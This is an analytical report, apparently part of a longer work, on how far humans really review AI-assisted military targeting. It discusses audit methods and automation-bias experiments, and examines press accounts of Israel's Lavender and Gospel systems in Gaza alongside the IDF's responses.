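How armies have used such weapons is harder to establish than what the weapons are built to do. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) covers 24 models using open sources, including manufacturers' brochures. A brochure is decent evidence that a manufacturer offers an autonomous mode, but not that a soldier has ever switched it on. Combat footage can prove that a drone hit a truck without showing whether a person or a machine chose the target.

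Confirmed strikes by the one-way attack drones that American forces have fielded in 2025 and 2026 are also weak evidence of delegation without information about how the drones found their targets. "One-way" means only that the drone destroys itself in the attack. It is an autonomous weapon if its software searches an area and picks something to hit, but if it flies to coordinates that a planner entered before launch, a person chose the target, much as with a cruise missile.

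A soldier at a screen aims and fires a remotely operated gun, though the gun may look like a robot. With some AI-aided sights, the soldier marks a target and the software delays the shot until it calculates a hit, so the software controls when the gun fires but the soldier still chooses whom to shoot. SIPRI puts robotic sentry weapons in a separate category and gives as its example the Super aEgis II, made by the South Korean company DODAAM. Even if a maker advertises that a gun can find and shoot people unaided, an army may still have a soldier fire it.

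### How often the target is a person

On the public evidence, machines rarely make the decision to fire at a person, with the very large exception of landmines. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for new law on autonomous weapons, points out that autonomous targeting mostly began at sea and in the air, where there is less to confuse a sensor. It adds that landmines also use sensors to detect a target and apply force. Whoever lays an anti-personnel mine chooses where it goes, but a footstep sets it off and no person approves the individual death, though it seems a stretch to call the detonation a decision.

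Leaving mines aside, weapons able to find and attack targets by themselves were at the time mostly defensive and under human supervision, according to SIPRI findings summarised in the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017). The article adds that recognition software quickly got worse in cluttered surroundings. That software has improved a great deal since, and Stop Killer Robots describes weapons with a growing range of capabilities. But a rocket commander in ordinary clothes looks much like a civilian, and no description sets him apart the way speed and course can identify an incoming missile.

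The best-known possible exception comes from Libya. Bode's *Autonomous Drones* notes that a 2021 United Nations report suggested that a drone had attacked targets there without human supervision after activation. That doesn't establish that the drone selected and killed a person, and it isn't evidence about American or Israeli practice.

There could be cases that outsiders haven't recognised, because a military has little reason to publish which mode a weapon was in, and wreckage may not reveal it. The best-documented deaths at or near grade 4 involving the American or Israeli military are probably still those of the three airmen whom Patriot batteries killed in 2003. In both shootdowns, the software had reported a missile. The public evidence on software that identifies people as targets mostly concerns systems that pass the name to an officer for approval.

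## How can one tell real review from a signature?

An officer can leave the same record after studying a target as after approving it with little scrutiny: a name, a time and an approval. The review is real if the officer would probably have noticed a mistake by the machine. Nobody can observe that directly for a single strike, so investigators have to infer it from things they can count, such as the seconds spent on each target, the number of targets rejected and the number of files opened.

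### A thousand names a day

In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 people a day as rocket commanders, and 10% of the names are wrong. The software then wrongly lists 100 people each day, and nobody knows which ones.

Press reports about Gaza have cited reviews of 20 seconds per name. At that rate, one officer would finish a list of 1,000 names in about 5.6 hours. At 30 minutes per name, the same list would take 500 hours, or a full day's work for 63 officers on eight-hour shifts without a break. An army that wants to spend half an hour on each name has to find those officers or nominate fewer people.

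Now suppose reviewers reject 0.5% of the names, or five a day. Even if all five are mistakes, the reviewers have caught only 5% of the errors and approved at least 95 wrong names. One can work this out without knowing how long anybody looked, but it depends entirely on the software's error rate. Here are the same five rejections with other error rates:

| Wrong names among the 1,000 | Largest share that five rejections could catch | Wrong names approved, at least |
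|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 | 25% | 15 |
| 100 | 5% | 95 |

If the error rate is unknown, a high approval rate alone doesn't prove that reviewers are rubber-stamping, as a critic might argue, or that the software is good, as an army might. If five of 1,000 names are wrong, reviewers could approve 99.5% of the list and have made no mistakes. If 100 are wrong, the same approval rate means that review made almost no difference.

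A high override rate can mislead too. An officer who rejected one name in ten at random would reject 100 names, as many as there were mistakes, but he would catch only about ten of the mistakes and reject about 90 real commanders. Override rates also count changes other than rejections. If an officer picked a smaller bomb in 300 cases and accepted every name, his override rate would be 30%. He may have saved some neighbours, but he never questioned whether the targets were correctly identified. The rate is much more useful if it separates rejected identifications from other changes.

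### Seconds and shifts

Time per decision is mainly useful for ruling out review. Nobody can read the transcripts of a dozen phone calls in 20 seconds, so an officer who approved a name that fast didn't read them at that point. A long decision is weaker evidence that review took place, because the officer may have been waiting for an aircraft or left the file open while doing something else.

If nobody timed the decisions, dividing the length of a shift by the number of targets per reviewer gives the maximum average time spent on each. An officer who approves 400 names in an eight-hour shift can't have averaged more than 72 seconds per name. But the officer may have spent an hour on two hard cases and a few seconds on most of the others.

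Staff numbers are harder to interpret. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. We cannot tell from these figures whether most of the 2,000 were copying coordinates from one screen to another or many of them were checking evidence that nobody checks now.

A short final check may also follow long earlier work. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that in 2015 planners could need more than 45 days to get a target in Syria approved. Under Israel's published procedure, an analyst investigates a target before an officer approves it. JUSTICE, a journal of Jewish lawyers and jurists, defends Israeli practice partly by arguing that a series of steps confirms that each target is military. If those steps work as described, anyone who times only the last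 one will badly underestimate how much review took place.

Good early review also lowers the final officer's rejection rate. If analysts had removed 98 of the 100 wrong names, the officer would see 902 names, two of them wrong, and he would be right to approve nearly all of them.

A fair count of review time adds up the time people spend at every stage, but only on the question at issue. Hours spent watching to see whether a man is home don't count as checking who he is. What the software replaced also matters. A former Israeli military leader cited in the NZ Herald said that image recognition could cut a week's work to 30 minutes. That is a pure gain if analysts used to spend the week scrolling through satellite pictures, but less of one if they spent part of it questioning what they saw.

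### Files, sources and logs

A more direct test for nominal approval is how often the reviewer opened the underlying evidence. An officer who opened the call transcripts for 30 out of 1,000 names can have checked the calls for at most 30 of them. But opening a file takes one click, and officers who know that their supervisors count clicks will probably open files whether or not they read them. The file may also contain only the software's own summary of why it picked the man, and even a careful reading of that summary isn't an independent check.

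Another possible safeguard is to require several sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that other kinds of intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources, should corroborate a machine's identification. How much this helps depends on whether the sources make the same mistakes. Suppose the software wrongly identifies 100 people. A second source whose errors are unrelated to the software's might wrongly confirm 20 of them. Another program reading the same phone records might confirm all 100, and every file would still list two sources. An auditor therefore has to trace where each source's information came from.

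All of this requires logs that record the software's role. An analyst may copy a name from the software into a nomination form, where it then looks like the analyst's own idea. A useful log would record the software's recommendation and version, what the reviewer saw, and what the reviewer decided and why.

Even a complete log of approvals leaves out the options the software never presented. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options long before he is aware that anyone has made a choice. If the software never suggests waiting until the target drives somewhere alone, the officer can't accept or reject that option, so its absence doesn't affect his override rate.

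### Planting errors to test reviewers

Seeding means putting known errors among the real cases to see whether reviewers catch them. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the scan of an ordinary bag. A targeting staff could add 20 files on people it knows to be harmless, such as the plumber with suspicious customers. If reviewers reject 12, they catch roughly 60% of such errors, though with 20 tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

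The result also helps to estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose they rejected 30 real nominations as well, and an investigation confirmed that all 30 were mistakes. If those 30 were about 60% of all the mistaken nominations, there were about 50 in total, and reviewers approved about 20 of them.

Seeding, or planting known errors among the software's recommendations, comes closest to measuring whether reviewers catch mistakes, because somebody knows the right answers in advance. It fails if the planted errors are easier to spot than the software's own, which is a real risk because staff can only plant the kinds of error they have already discovered. It also fails if reviewers can tell they are being tested. A planted name must never reach a pilot. The safest way to ensure that is to use old cases on a separate copy of the system, but reviewers may well guess why.

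### What the experiments found

Psychologists were running controlled tests of this kind long before militaries had AI targeting software. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut that replaces a careful search for information. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where people miss something because the machine didn't flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow its wrong advice. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy at West Point, recounts a finding that flight crews followed wrong automated cues more often than crews with a paper checklist did, and talked less before deciding. This matters for a strike cell, the team that prepares and approves strikes, because a second person adds little safety if the team stops discussing a decision once the machine has given its answer.

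*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the biggest test in a national-security setting, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. (Horowitz is the same official who explained the Pentagon's autonomy directive to reporters that year.) After five practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail, with seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then got advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right and whether its source was described as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

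People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, which fades as people learn more.

But changing an answer is an improvement when the advice is right. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, where guessing would give 2.5. Someone who can barely tell the aircraft apart may be sensible to defer to a system described as well tested. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows AI advice than of who relies on it too much.

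In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, which a careful look could settle, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. These are shares of all trials, including those where the AI was right. For trials where the AI was wrong, the paper estimates rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. These rates better indicate how often a reviewer would accept a bad nomination.

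The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which it calls algorithm aversion, meaning undue distrust of a machine. That figure is probably too high. The paper describes these as trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but its total of 516 cadet trials is about what one would expect if it had counted every easy round with AI advice, including those where the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and changed nothing would count as having rejected good advice. The paper does acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

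*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, describes Israeli experiments that came closer to real targeting decisions by using a replica of a military targeting system. The abstract, which the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, gives the sample as 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

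This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but weaker evidence that they check what the machine proposes. If officers approved 80% of the human analysts' targets and 70% of the machine's (invented figures), they would be averse to the algorithm but might not have examined either set. To tell whether they were reviewing targets, one would need to know how often they rejected the wrong ones in particular.

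Overall accuracy can also hide a lower standard of evidence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, a 2026 experiment, found that people given recommendations needed less evidence before saying yes, even though measures of their performance looked much the same. Experts were better at telling cases apart, but their threshold shifted too. In targeting, an officer who had started to accept weaker evidence would approve more real commanders but also more civilians, so a score that combined correct and mistaken approvals might hardly change.

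### How far this carries over to a strike cell

In the aircraft experiments, people decided for themselves before they saw any advice. An officer reviewing nominations usually starts with the machine's answer, since software named the man he is looking at. The 8% for cadets therefore comes from a procedure that probably protected them from automation bias. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Officers might be less careful in checking software that is right nine times in ten than cadets were in checking advice that often contradicted them.

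The cadets' survey also took a median of only 12 minutes, whereas an officer may do the job for months, and a tool's influence can change over that time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research on Kentucky judges who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations but gradually returned to their old habits. The influence could presumably also grow if months pass without a visible mistake. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) examines how experiments should measure such changes.

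Some differences, though, suggest that targeting officers may be less prone to automation bias than many study participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the task. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and when studies of experts doing their real jobs did find bias, it was much weaker. Targeting officers are trained for their task, and they know that somebody may die. The Australian Army Research Centre, which recorded people's behaviour in realistic simulations, suggests that users may sometimes give a support tool's data no weight at all.

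But expertise helps only if the officer has time to use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a form and a call to the commander, officers will probably reject fewer targets, whatever they think of AI.

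The experiments make it hard to argue that people simply obey machines. But they don't settle how an officer behaves on his ninetieth day, with 1,000 names to review and a commander who wants more targets. Results from Israeli or American seeding tests would be far better evidence of that.

### Explanations, training and delays

An explanation helps if it gives the reviewer something to check. "Called a known commander 14 times" is useful to an officer who can listen to the calls. If he can't, it mostly makes the system's recommendation more convincing. In the Israeli experiment, explanations made people less averse to the system and, according to the abstract, also encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Trusting the system more helps only when it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that systems work best when their design pushes users to verify the output independently,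 and that simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

Training probably helps, but the West Point result doesn't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice against 52% for the civilians, and the paper concedes that it can't show their training caused the difference. They also responded more to how well tested the source was said to be than to whether it was an AI. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the description was favourable and 4.6% when it wasn't, which seems a healthy habit if the description is true.

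People who understand an automated system can still fail to pay attention while using it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a set of case studies from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how Tesla's president drove past his exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was absorbed in emails and calls. CSET recommends qualification standards for users, consistent interfaces and regular policy reviews.

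CSET's military case study suggests that an organisation can shape how much its crews rely on automation. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis have similar automatic modes, but the Army trained its crews to trust the system, while the Navy kept several sailors involved in identifying each contact. A comparison of two services can't isolate the cause, and a Navy Aegis crew still shot down Iran Air Flight 655. If a unit's orders tell officers to accept whatever the software recommends, testing individual officers for bias will miss the main problem, which is the orders.

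Officers can wait out a forced delay without reviewing anything. If the approve button stayed locked for two minutes per name, the invented list of 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, so the army would need at least five officers a day, and they still might not read the files. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making people record their own judgement before they see the machine's. For nominations, that could mean giving the officer a mixture of files on people the software had and hadn't named, with the scores hidden. This is slow, but he would have to identify the commanders himself because he couldn't see the software's answer.

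The same work recommends asking reviewers for reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Officers can end up pasting in a stock phrase as their reason. An audit is harder to fake if the auditors start from the raw evidence and don't know what the reviewer decided. In the invented case, at least 95 of the 995 approved names are wrong, so a random sample of 50 should contain about five mistakes. The army could then estimate the missing error rate, but the audit could help people in the sample only if it was done before the strikes.

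## How did Israel pick people to kill in Gaza, and how much did officers check?

Early in the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom a program called Lavender had marked as militants. They found that Lavender was correct in about 90% of cases. According to officers who served in the war, the army took this result as a reason to stop checking. About two weeks into the war, it gave officers blanket permission to adopt Lavender's lists without investigating the names on them.

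This account comes from +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), for which the journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous intelligence officers who had worked with the targeting software during the war. +972, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published the investigation with Local Call, its Hebrew-language partner. The IDF rejects much of what the officers said.

The army needed such lists because it had decided to target far more people. The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars it bombed only senior commanders in their homes. Before each strike, an officer had to "incriminate" the man by cross-checking the evidence of his seniority, finding his address and phone number, and establishing when he was at home. Staff could do this for a few dozen people. After Hamas-led fighters killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing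 a target of this kind, whatever his rank. There were tens of thousands of these men, and B., a senior officer, said Israel hadn't routinely tracked the junior ones before the war.

### A score for almost everyone

Lavender starts with people whom Israel already believes to belong to the military wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The software learns which characteristics these people share. It then looks for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives nearly everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant.

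In a 2021 book, Yossi Sariel, who commanded Israel's signals intelligence unit, Unit 8200, proposed a "target machine" much like Lavender. His examples of useful features for it included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, three people familiar with the systems said Lavender used similar features, and that a person's score could also rise if his name appeared in Hamas files.

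Lavender probably uses a method called "positive-unlabelled learning". The head of Unit 8200's data science centre described a tool that uses it in a 2023 lecture, and Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method learns from a list of known militants and a large population the army knows little about, which includes both civilians and militants it hasn't found. An ordinary classifier would also need examples of known civilians.

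In a standard version, the software first estimates how likely someone with certain features is to be on the list of known militants. It then divides that figure by the share of all militants who are on the list. Suppose 5% of people with those features are on it. If the army knows one militant in ten, the estimated chance that such a person is a militant is 5% divided by 10%, or 50%. If it knows one in five, the estimate is 25%. The result depends on a guess about how many militants the army hasn't found. It also assumes that the known militants are typical of the rest, which seems doubtful if Israel had mostly tracked senior men and was now looking for junior ones. Nothing public shows which version Lavender uses or how its developers dealt with these problems.

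The list of known militants may also have included people who weren't militants. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, told Abraham that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. Software trained on this data would treat a rescue worker's calling habits as a sign of militancy, and would then be more likely to flag other civilians with the same habits.

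### Moving the cut-off

Someone has to decide how high a score must be for a person to be nominated. In his lecture, the data science chief said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people of flesh and blood made the decisions. Setting a threshold is a human decision, but it settles thousands of cases at once, and whoever makes it needn't know anything about the individuals.

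B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, officers lowered the threshold for attack, and their superiors shouted at them to bring more targets. He said that when the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. B. is the only source for the lowered threshold, though the pressure he describes fits others' accounts of adding names whenever the pace of attacks fell.

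The best-known figure, 37,000 people marked, has broader support, since four of the six officers gave it to Abraham. B. said this was the list's peak and that the number changed all the time, depending on where the cut-off was set.

### What the 90% measured

The obvious estimate that 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong (ten per cent) is much less reliable than it looks.

Sampling error is the smallest problem. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 mistakes, the true error rate could plausibly have been between 7% and 14%, which would mean that roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people on a list of 37,000 were there by mistake.

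The cut-off matters more, because a sample taken at one cut-off gives the error rate only at that cut-off. If officers later lowered it, the new names were probably wrong more often. Lavender had 2.3 million people to score, so marking just one in 600 of those who weren't militants would produce about 3,700 wrong names. If a lower cut-off doubled that rate to one in 300, there would be about 7,400 wrong names, or 18% of the list, assuming the change added no more militants.

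It is also unclear what counted as correct. Abraham writes that the staff tested whether Lavender had identified a person's affiliation with Hamas, but he then treats the other 10% as people outside its military wing. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry is affiliated with Hamas without being a fighter. If the staff counted such people as correct, more than 10% of those named were outside the military wing. The evidence the staff checked the names against is also unknown. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, a later survey of the reporting, rightly cautions that nobody independent has audited the accuracy figure.

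Being on the list did not make someone an approved target, and many people on it were never attacked. Officers still had to locate each person and consider the expected civilian deaths. The army apparently spared junior suspects who lived in high-rise blocks because it didn't want to use an expensive bomb on them. B. spoke of killing "thousands". If the army had attacked 5,000 people on the list (an invented figure) and the list's mistakes were spread evenly, about 500 of the intended targets would have been the wrong people.

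The officers also disagree about how long the mass strikes lasted. E. told +972 Magazine that the army bombed junior militants on a large scale only in the first week or two, then stopped, mainly to save munitions. But the blanket permission came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that everyone Lavender had marked went into the tracking software only a few weeks after that. If E. is right, few of the mass strikes can have happened under that permission. The officers may have seen different parts of the campaign. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating large numbers of junior targets for attacks on homes.

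### Twenty seconds

The officers said that once the army trusted the lists, the only identity check they had to make before approving a strike on a junior suspect's home was that he was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list meant the machine had probably made a mistake. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target at this stage, which is long enough to tell a male voice from a female one, and handled dozens a day. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

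The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work. The claim that officers checked only whether the target was male has better support, because Abraham attributes it to several sources and another person told the Washington Post that at certain times the army required no other corroboration. On the question of who the target was, this process is grade 3 on the scale above, a recommendation with a signature.

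The check could catch some errors, such as a suspect's phone that his wife now had, but not a phone he had given to his son, his older brother or another man. B. said such cases accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. The check also wouldn't protect the plumber with suspicious customers, or reliably protect boys. One source said Lavender had marked some minors.

At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. Nobody claims that every marked person got this check, so the figure only shows how little human time the procedure could require. B.'s workload is perhaps more revealing. If "dozens" meant 50 names a day, his checks took less than 17 minutes a day. He had other things to do, but the length of his shift can't explain why he didn't open a file.

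The army as a whole wasn't hopelessly short of people either. About 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, according to the Post's sources. Spending half an hour on each of 37,000 names would take 18,500 hours, or roughly eight shifts per soldier. In practice it would have taken longer, because the soldiers also worked on building targets and not all were analysts. But this suggests that a real check would have slowed the bombing, perhaps by weeks, and that the army chose not to wait. RUSI similarly judged that Israel's use of AI in Gaza had been more about speed than accuracy.

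Some of the officers defended that choice. One said that a target was worth an intelligence officer's time to verify only if he was a senior commander, and that in war one had to accept the machine's margin of error for the rest. He acknowledged that this included attacking people by mistake. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving soldier may be too quick to see people as militants, which is a good reason to let software help choose whom to investigate, but it doesn't explain why nobody should then investigate them.

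### Finding the man at home

Lavender produced names, but the army also needed a place and time to bomb. It usually chose the target's family home at night. The officers told Abraham that this was easier for intelligence staff because surveillance systems could automatically link almost anyone in Gaza to a house.

Several programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", then tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer marked the house for bombing. In the first two weeks, staff entered several thousand people into such systems, including members of Hamas's elite Nukhba force, its anti-tank crews and anyone who had crossed into Israel on 7 October. One source said staff later entered everyone Lavender had marked.

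Relatively low-ranking officers could decide whom to add, and anyone added could then become a target by going home. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. He said this made sense to him at the time but in retrospect seemed a serious decision.

Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. The tracking is therefore one of the better-supported parts of the account.

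Besides using phones to find people, the army used facial recognition, one soldier told the Post. He said it obtained live photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he wouldn't describe, and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed to identify people accurately, but some soldiers still worried because nobody had confirmed that those people were still active in Hamas.

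The New York Times reported in April 2025 on another tool, which estimates a caller's location from the audio of his calls. Israel used it in October 2023 to look for Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander it had already chosen as a target. The tool gave only an approximate location, and Israel bombed the area on 31 October. The strikes killed Biari and, according to Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, more than 125 civilians.

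Location evidence also goes out of date. Abraham's sources said that on several occasions the army bombed a house when the target wasn't in it, because officers hadn't verified his location in real time. B. described aircraft arriving at five in the morning to bomb the houses that officers had marked. If officers had last located a man's phone at his home at ten the previous evening, the evidence would be seven hours old. He might have gone to sleep somewhere else, while his wife and children were probably still at home.

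### When everyone changes phones

Even a recent phone location can be wrong. One common method estimates a phone's position from the cell towers it can reach, and another reads its GPS data. Human Rights Watch concludes that neither is accurate enough by itself for a precision attack. The cell-tower method became less accurate during the war because Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza and bombing had damaged the phone network. Even if the location is right, someone else may have the phone, because people in Gaza lost phones, swapped them and lent them to relatives.

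The same upheaval makes some of the features used to calculate a suspicion score less informative. On 13 October 2023 the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza within 24 hours. Everyone who obeyed changed address, which Sariel's book lists as a sign of militancy.

A hypothetical example shows how software trained on peacetime data could badly misjudge civilians in wartime. If 30% of militants and 3% of civilians change phones within a few months in peacetime, changing phones makes a person's odds of being a militant ten times higher. If those shares rise to 60% and 50% in wartime, changing phones raises the odds by only a fifth. The software would still multiply the odds by ten for everyone who changed phones, including half of all civilians.

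It is not known whether this happened. Human Rights Watch had no access to Lavender and couldn't establish exactly which data it uses, when the army used it or what other intelligence officers combined with it. The developers may have retrained the software or given such features less weight. Even without this problem, flagging people because of their contacts would pick up many civilians, because militants also phone their relatives, and ambulance crews and police phone people in the Hamas government. Abraham's sources said that Lavender mistakenly flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, as well as people who shared a name and nickname with an operative.

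Human Rights Watch considers positive-unlabelled learning inadequate for informing decisions about lawful targets. That seems right if the score alone determines who is targeted. The objection is weaker if analysts only use the score to choose whom to investigate first, because they can discard a poor lead after an hour's work. The strength of the objection therefore depends largely on how many of the leads they investigated.

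### How many sources an attack needed

The Post's investigation suggests that checking varied a great deal. Two of the people it interviewed said that before the war, the army required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction. When the war began, the army reduced the requirement to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

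Another person said the change first cut the work in half, which he thought was acceptable in a war, but then sometimes eliminated it, which he thought was unacceptable. Vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel, the army's system for nominating buildings, took from three minutes to five hours. The shortest of those reviews was nine times as long as B.'s.

These figures don't really contradict B.'s. An army that fights for months with hundreds of people producing targets will probably have several practices, depending on the unit, the week and the target's rank. But they do make it hard to treat 20 seconds as the normal length of an Israeli review. They make it just as hard to believe that an analyst independently investigated every name, since people in two separate newspaper investigations described attacks without any such step. (The two groups of anonymous witnesses could overlap.)

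An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the reports sent to senior commanders didn't show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person. One former senior official doubted that the people who wrote the reports always knew. A commander might reasonably have wanted to question a machine's identification more closely than an experienced analyst's, but he couldn't tell from the reports which one he was reading.

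### Mistakes in translation

Much of the evidence in a person's file was speech, and few Israeli targeting officers can have had time to listen to all of it. Mednick, Burke and Biesecker (2025) found in *Israel’s use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions about what could go*, an Associated Press investigation, that the army had relied heavily on automatic transcription and translation since October 2023. A call attached to someone's profile came with its time and the names and numbers of the people on it, but it took an extra step to listen to the original audio or read a translated transcript.

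The army says that someone who knows Arabic is supposed to check translations, but one intelligence officer told the AP that he had seen targeting mistakes based on wrong machine translations from Arabic to Hebrew. Two former senior military leaders told the Post that an internal audit had found that some of the army's Arabic-language systems couldn't interpret important slang. Hamas members often used *batikh*, watermelon, as a code word for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. According to three people, Unit 8200 had cut the number of its Arabic specialists as it hired engineers.

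Another officer told the AP about an error he had caught himself. The targeting system had wrongly identified a list of high-school students as potential fighters. The only incriminating evidence in several people's profiles was an attached spreadsheet with an Arabic title meaning "finals", which listed at least 1,000 students from one area who were due to sit exams. Anyone who opened the spreadsheet and could read Arabic would have seen the problem, but checking whether the target had a male voice would not have ruled out any of the teenage boys on the list.

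Errors caught before a strike, like this one, are easier to attribute to software than errors that ended in one. Sources in the Associated Press article *Concern grows as Israel uses US-made AI models during war* say that AI's part in a mistake is extremely hard to identify because officers combine AI output with so much other intelligence. The AP interviewed six current and former members of the Israeli army, including three reserve intelligence officers, and 14 current and former employees of technology companies.

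In November 2023, an Israeli airstrike in southern Lebanon hit Hoda Hijazi's car as she fled the fighting, killing her mother and her three daughters, aged 10, 12 and 14. A source with knowledge of the strike confirmed to the AP that the strike was a mistake. An Israeli intelligence officer said that AI had helped pinpoint all targets in the previous three years, and that humans would have decided to strike. He said the error could have happened at any point, from an old report that flagged the wrong house to a bomb that hit the wrong vehicle.

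### A database or a list of targets

The IDF told Abraham that it doesn't use AI to incriminate people and that no kill list of 37,000 people exists. It has called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day*, the IDF added in an explanation published in June 2024 that appearing in the database doesn't by itself make someone a lawful target. The table sets the IDF's statements beside the claims they come closest to answering.

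| Claim | Who makes it | The IDF's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender marked about 37,000 people | Four officers, to Abraham | No such kill list exists; Lavender is a database |
| About 10% of the names were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check | AI tools produce targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy |
| Officers could adopt the lists without examining the evidence | Several officers, to Abraham | An analyst must independently verify each target |
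| A review took 20 seconds | One officer, about his own work | The army examines each target individually |
| The army cut the required human sources from two to one | Two people, to the Post | An officer must sign off on every recommendation |
| Bad machine translations led to targeting mistakes | One officer, to the AP | An Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations |

Some of these positions and the claims beside them can both be true. An officer can sign off after only 20 seconds, and translations can go unchecked even if the rules say an Arabic speaker should check them.

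Even if Lavender is a database that cross-references phone records, addresses and chat groups, it could easily hold a score for each person. In a lecture, Unit 8200's data science chief described a system that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants, and Human Rights Watch thinks this was Lavender or a closely related system. The IDF might reply that the lecture was about a different tool. But even a plain list of names becomes a list of proposed targets if officers may bomb the people on it without finding out why they are there.

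Abraham's sources and the IDF contradict each other on the blanket permission. The sources say the army told officers to treat Lavender's output more or less as an order, while the IDF says its rules always required an analyst's independent examination. Both could be partly right if the written directive stayed in force while commanders told their staff to ignore it. The orders that reached the target rooms in October 2023 would settle the question, but they have not been published.

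## How did Israel produce building targets and civilian-death estimates so fast?

Lavender scored people, while a separate program, the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew), nominated buildings and other sites. The army first used the Gospel operationally in Gaza in 2021. In its public explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) writes that the program combines large amounts of data from separate datasets and suggests objects more likely to be linked to an armed group. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, a New York Times investigation (Kingsley, 2024), reports that the army's systems could cross-reference phone conversations, satellite images and mobile phone signals. The systems might suggest a warehouse, for instance, because a known militant's phone often connects near it and satellite images show lorries arriving at night.

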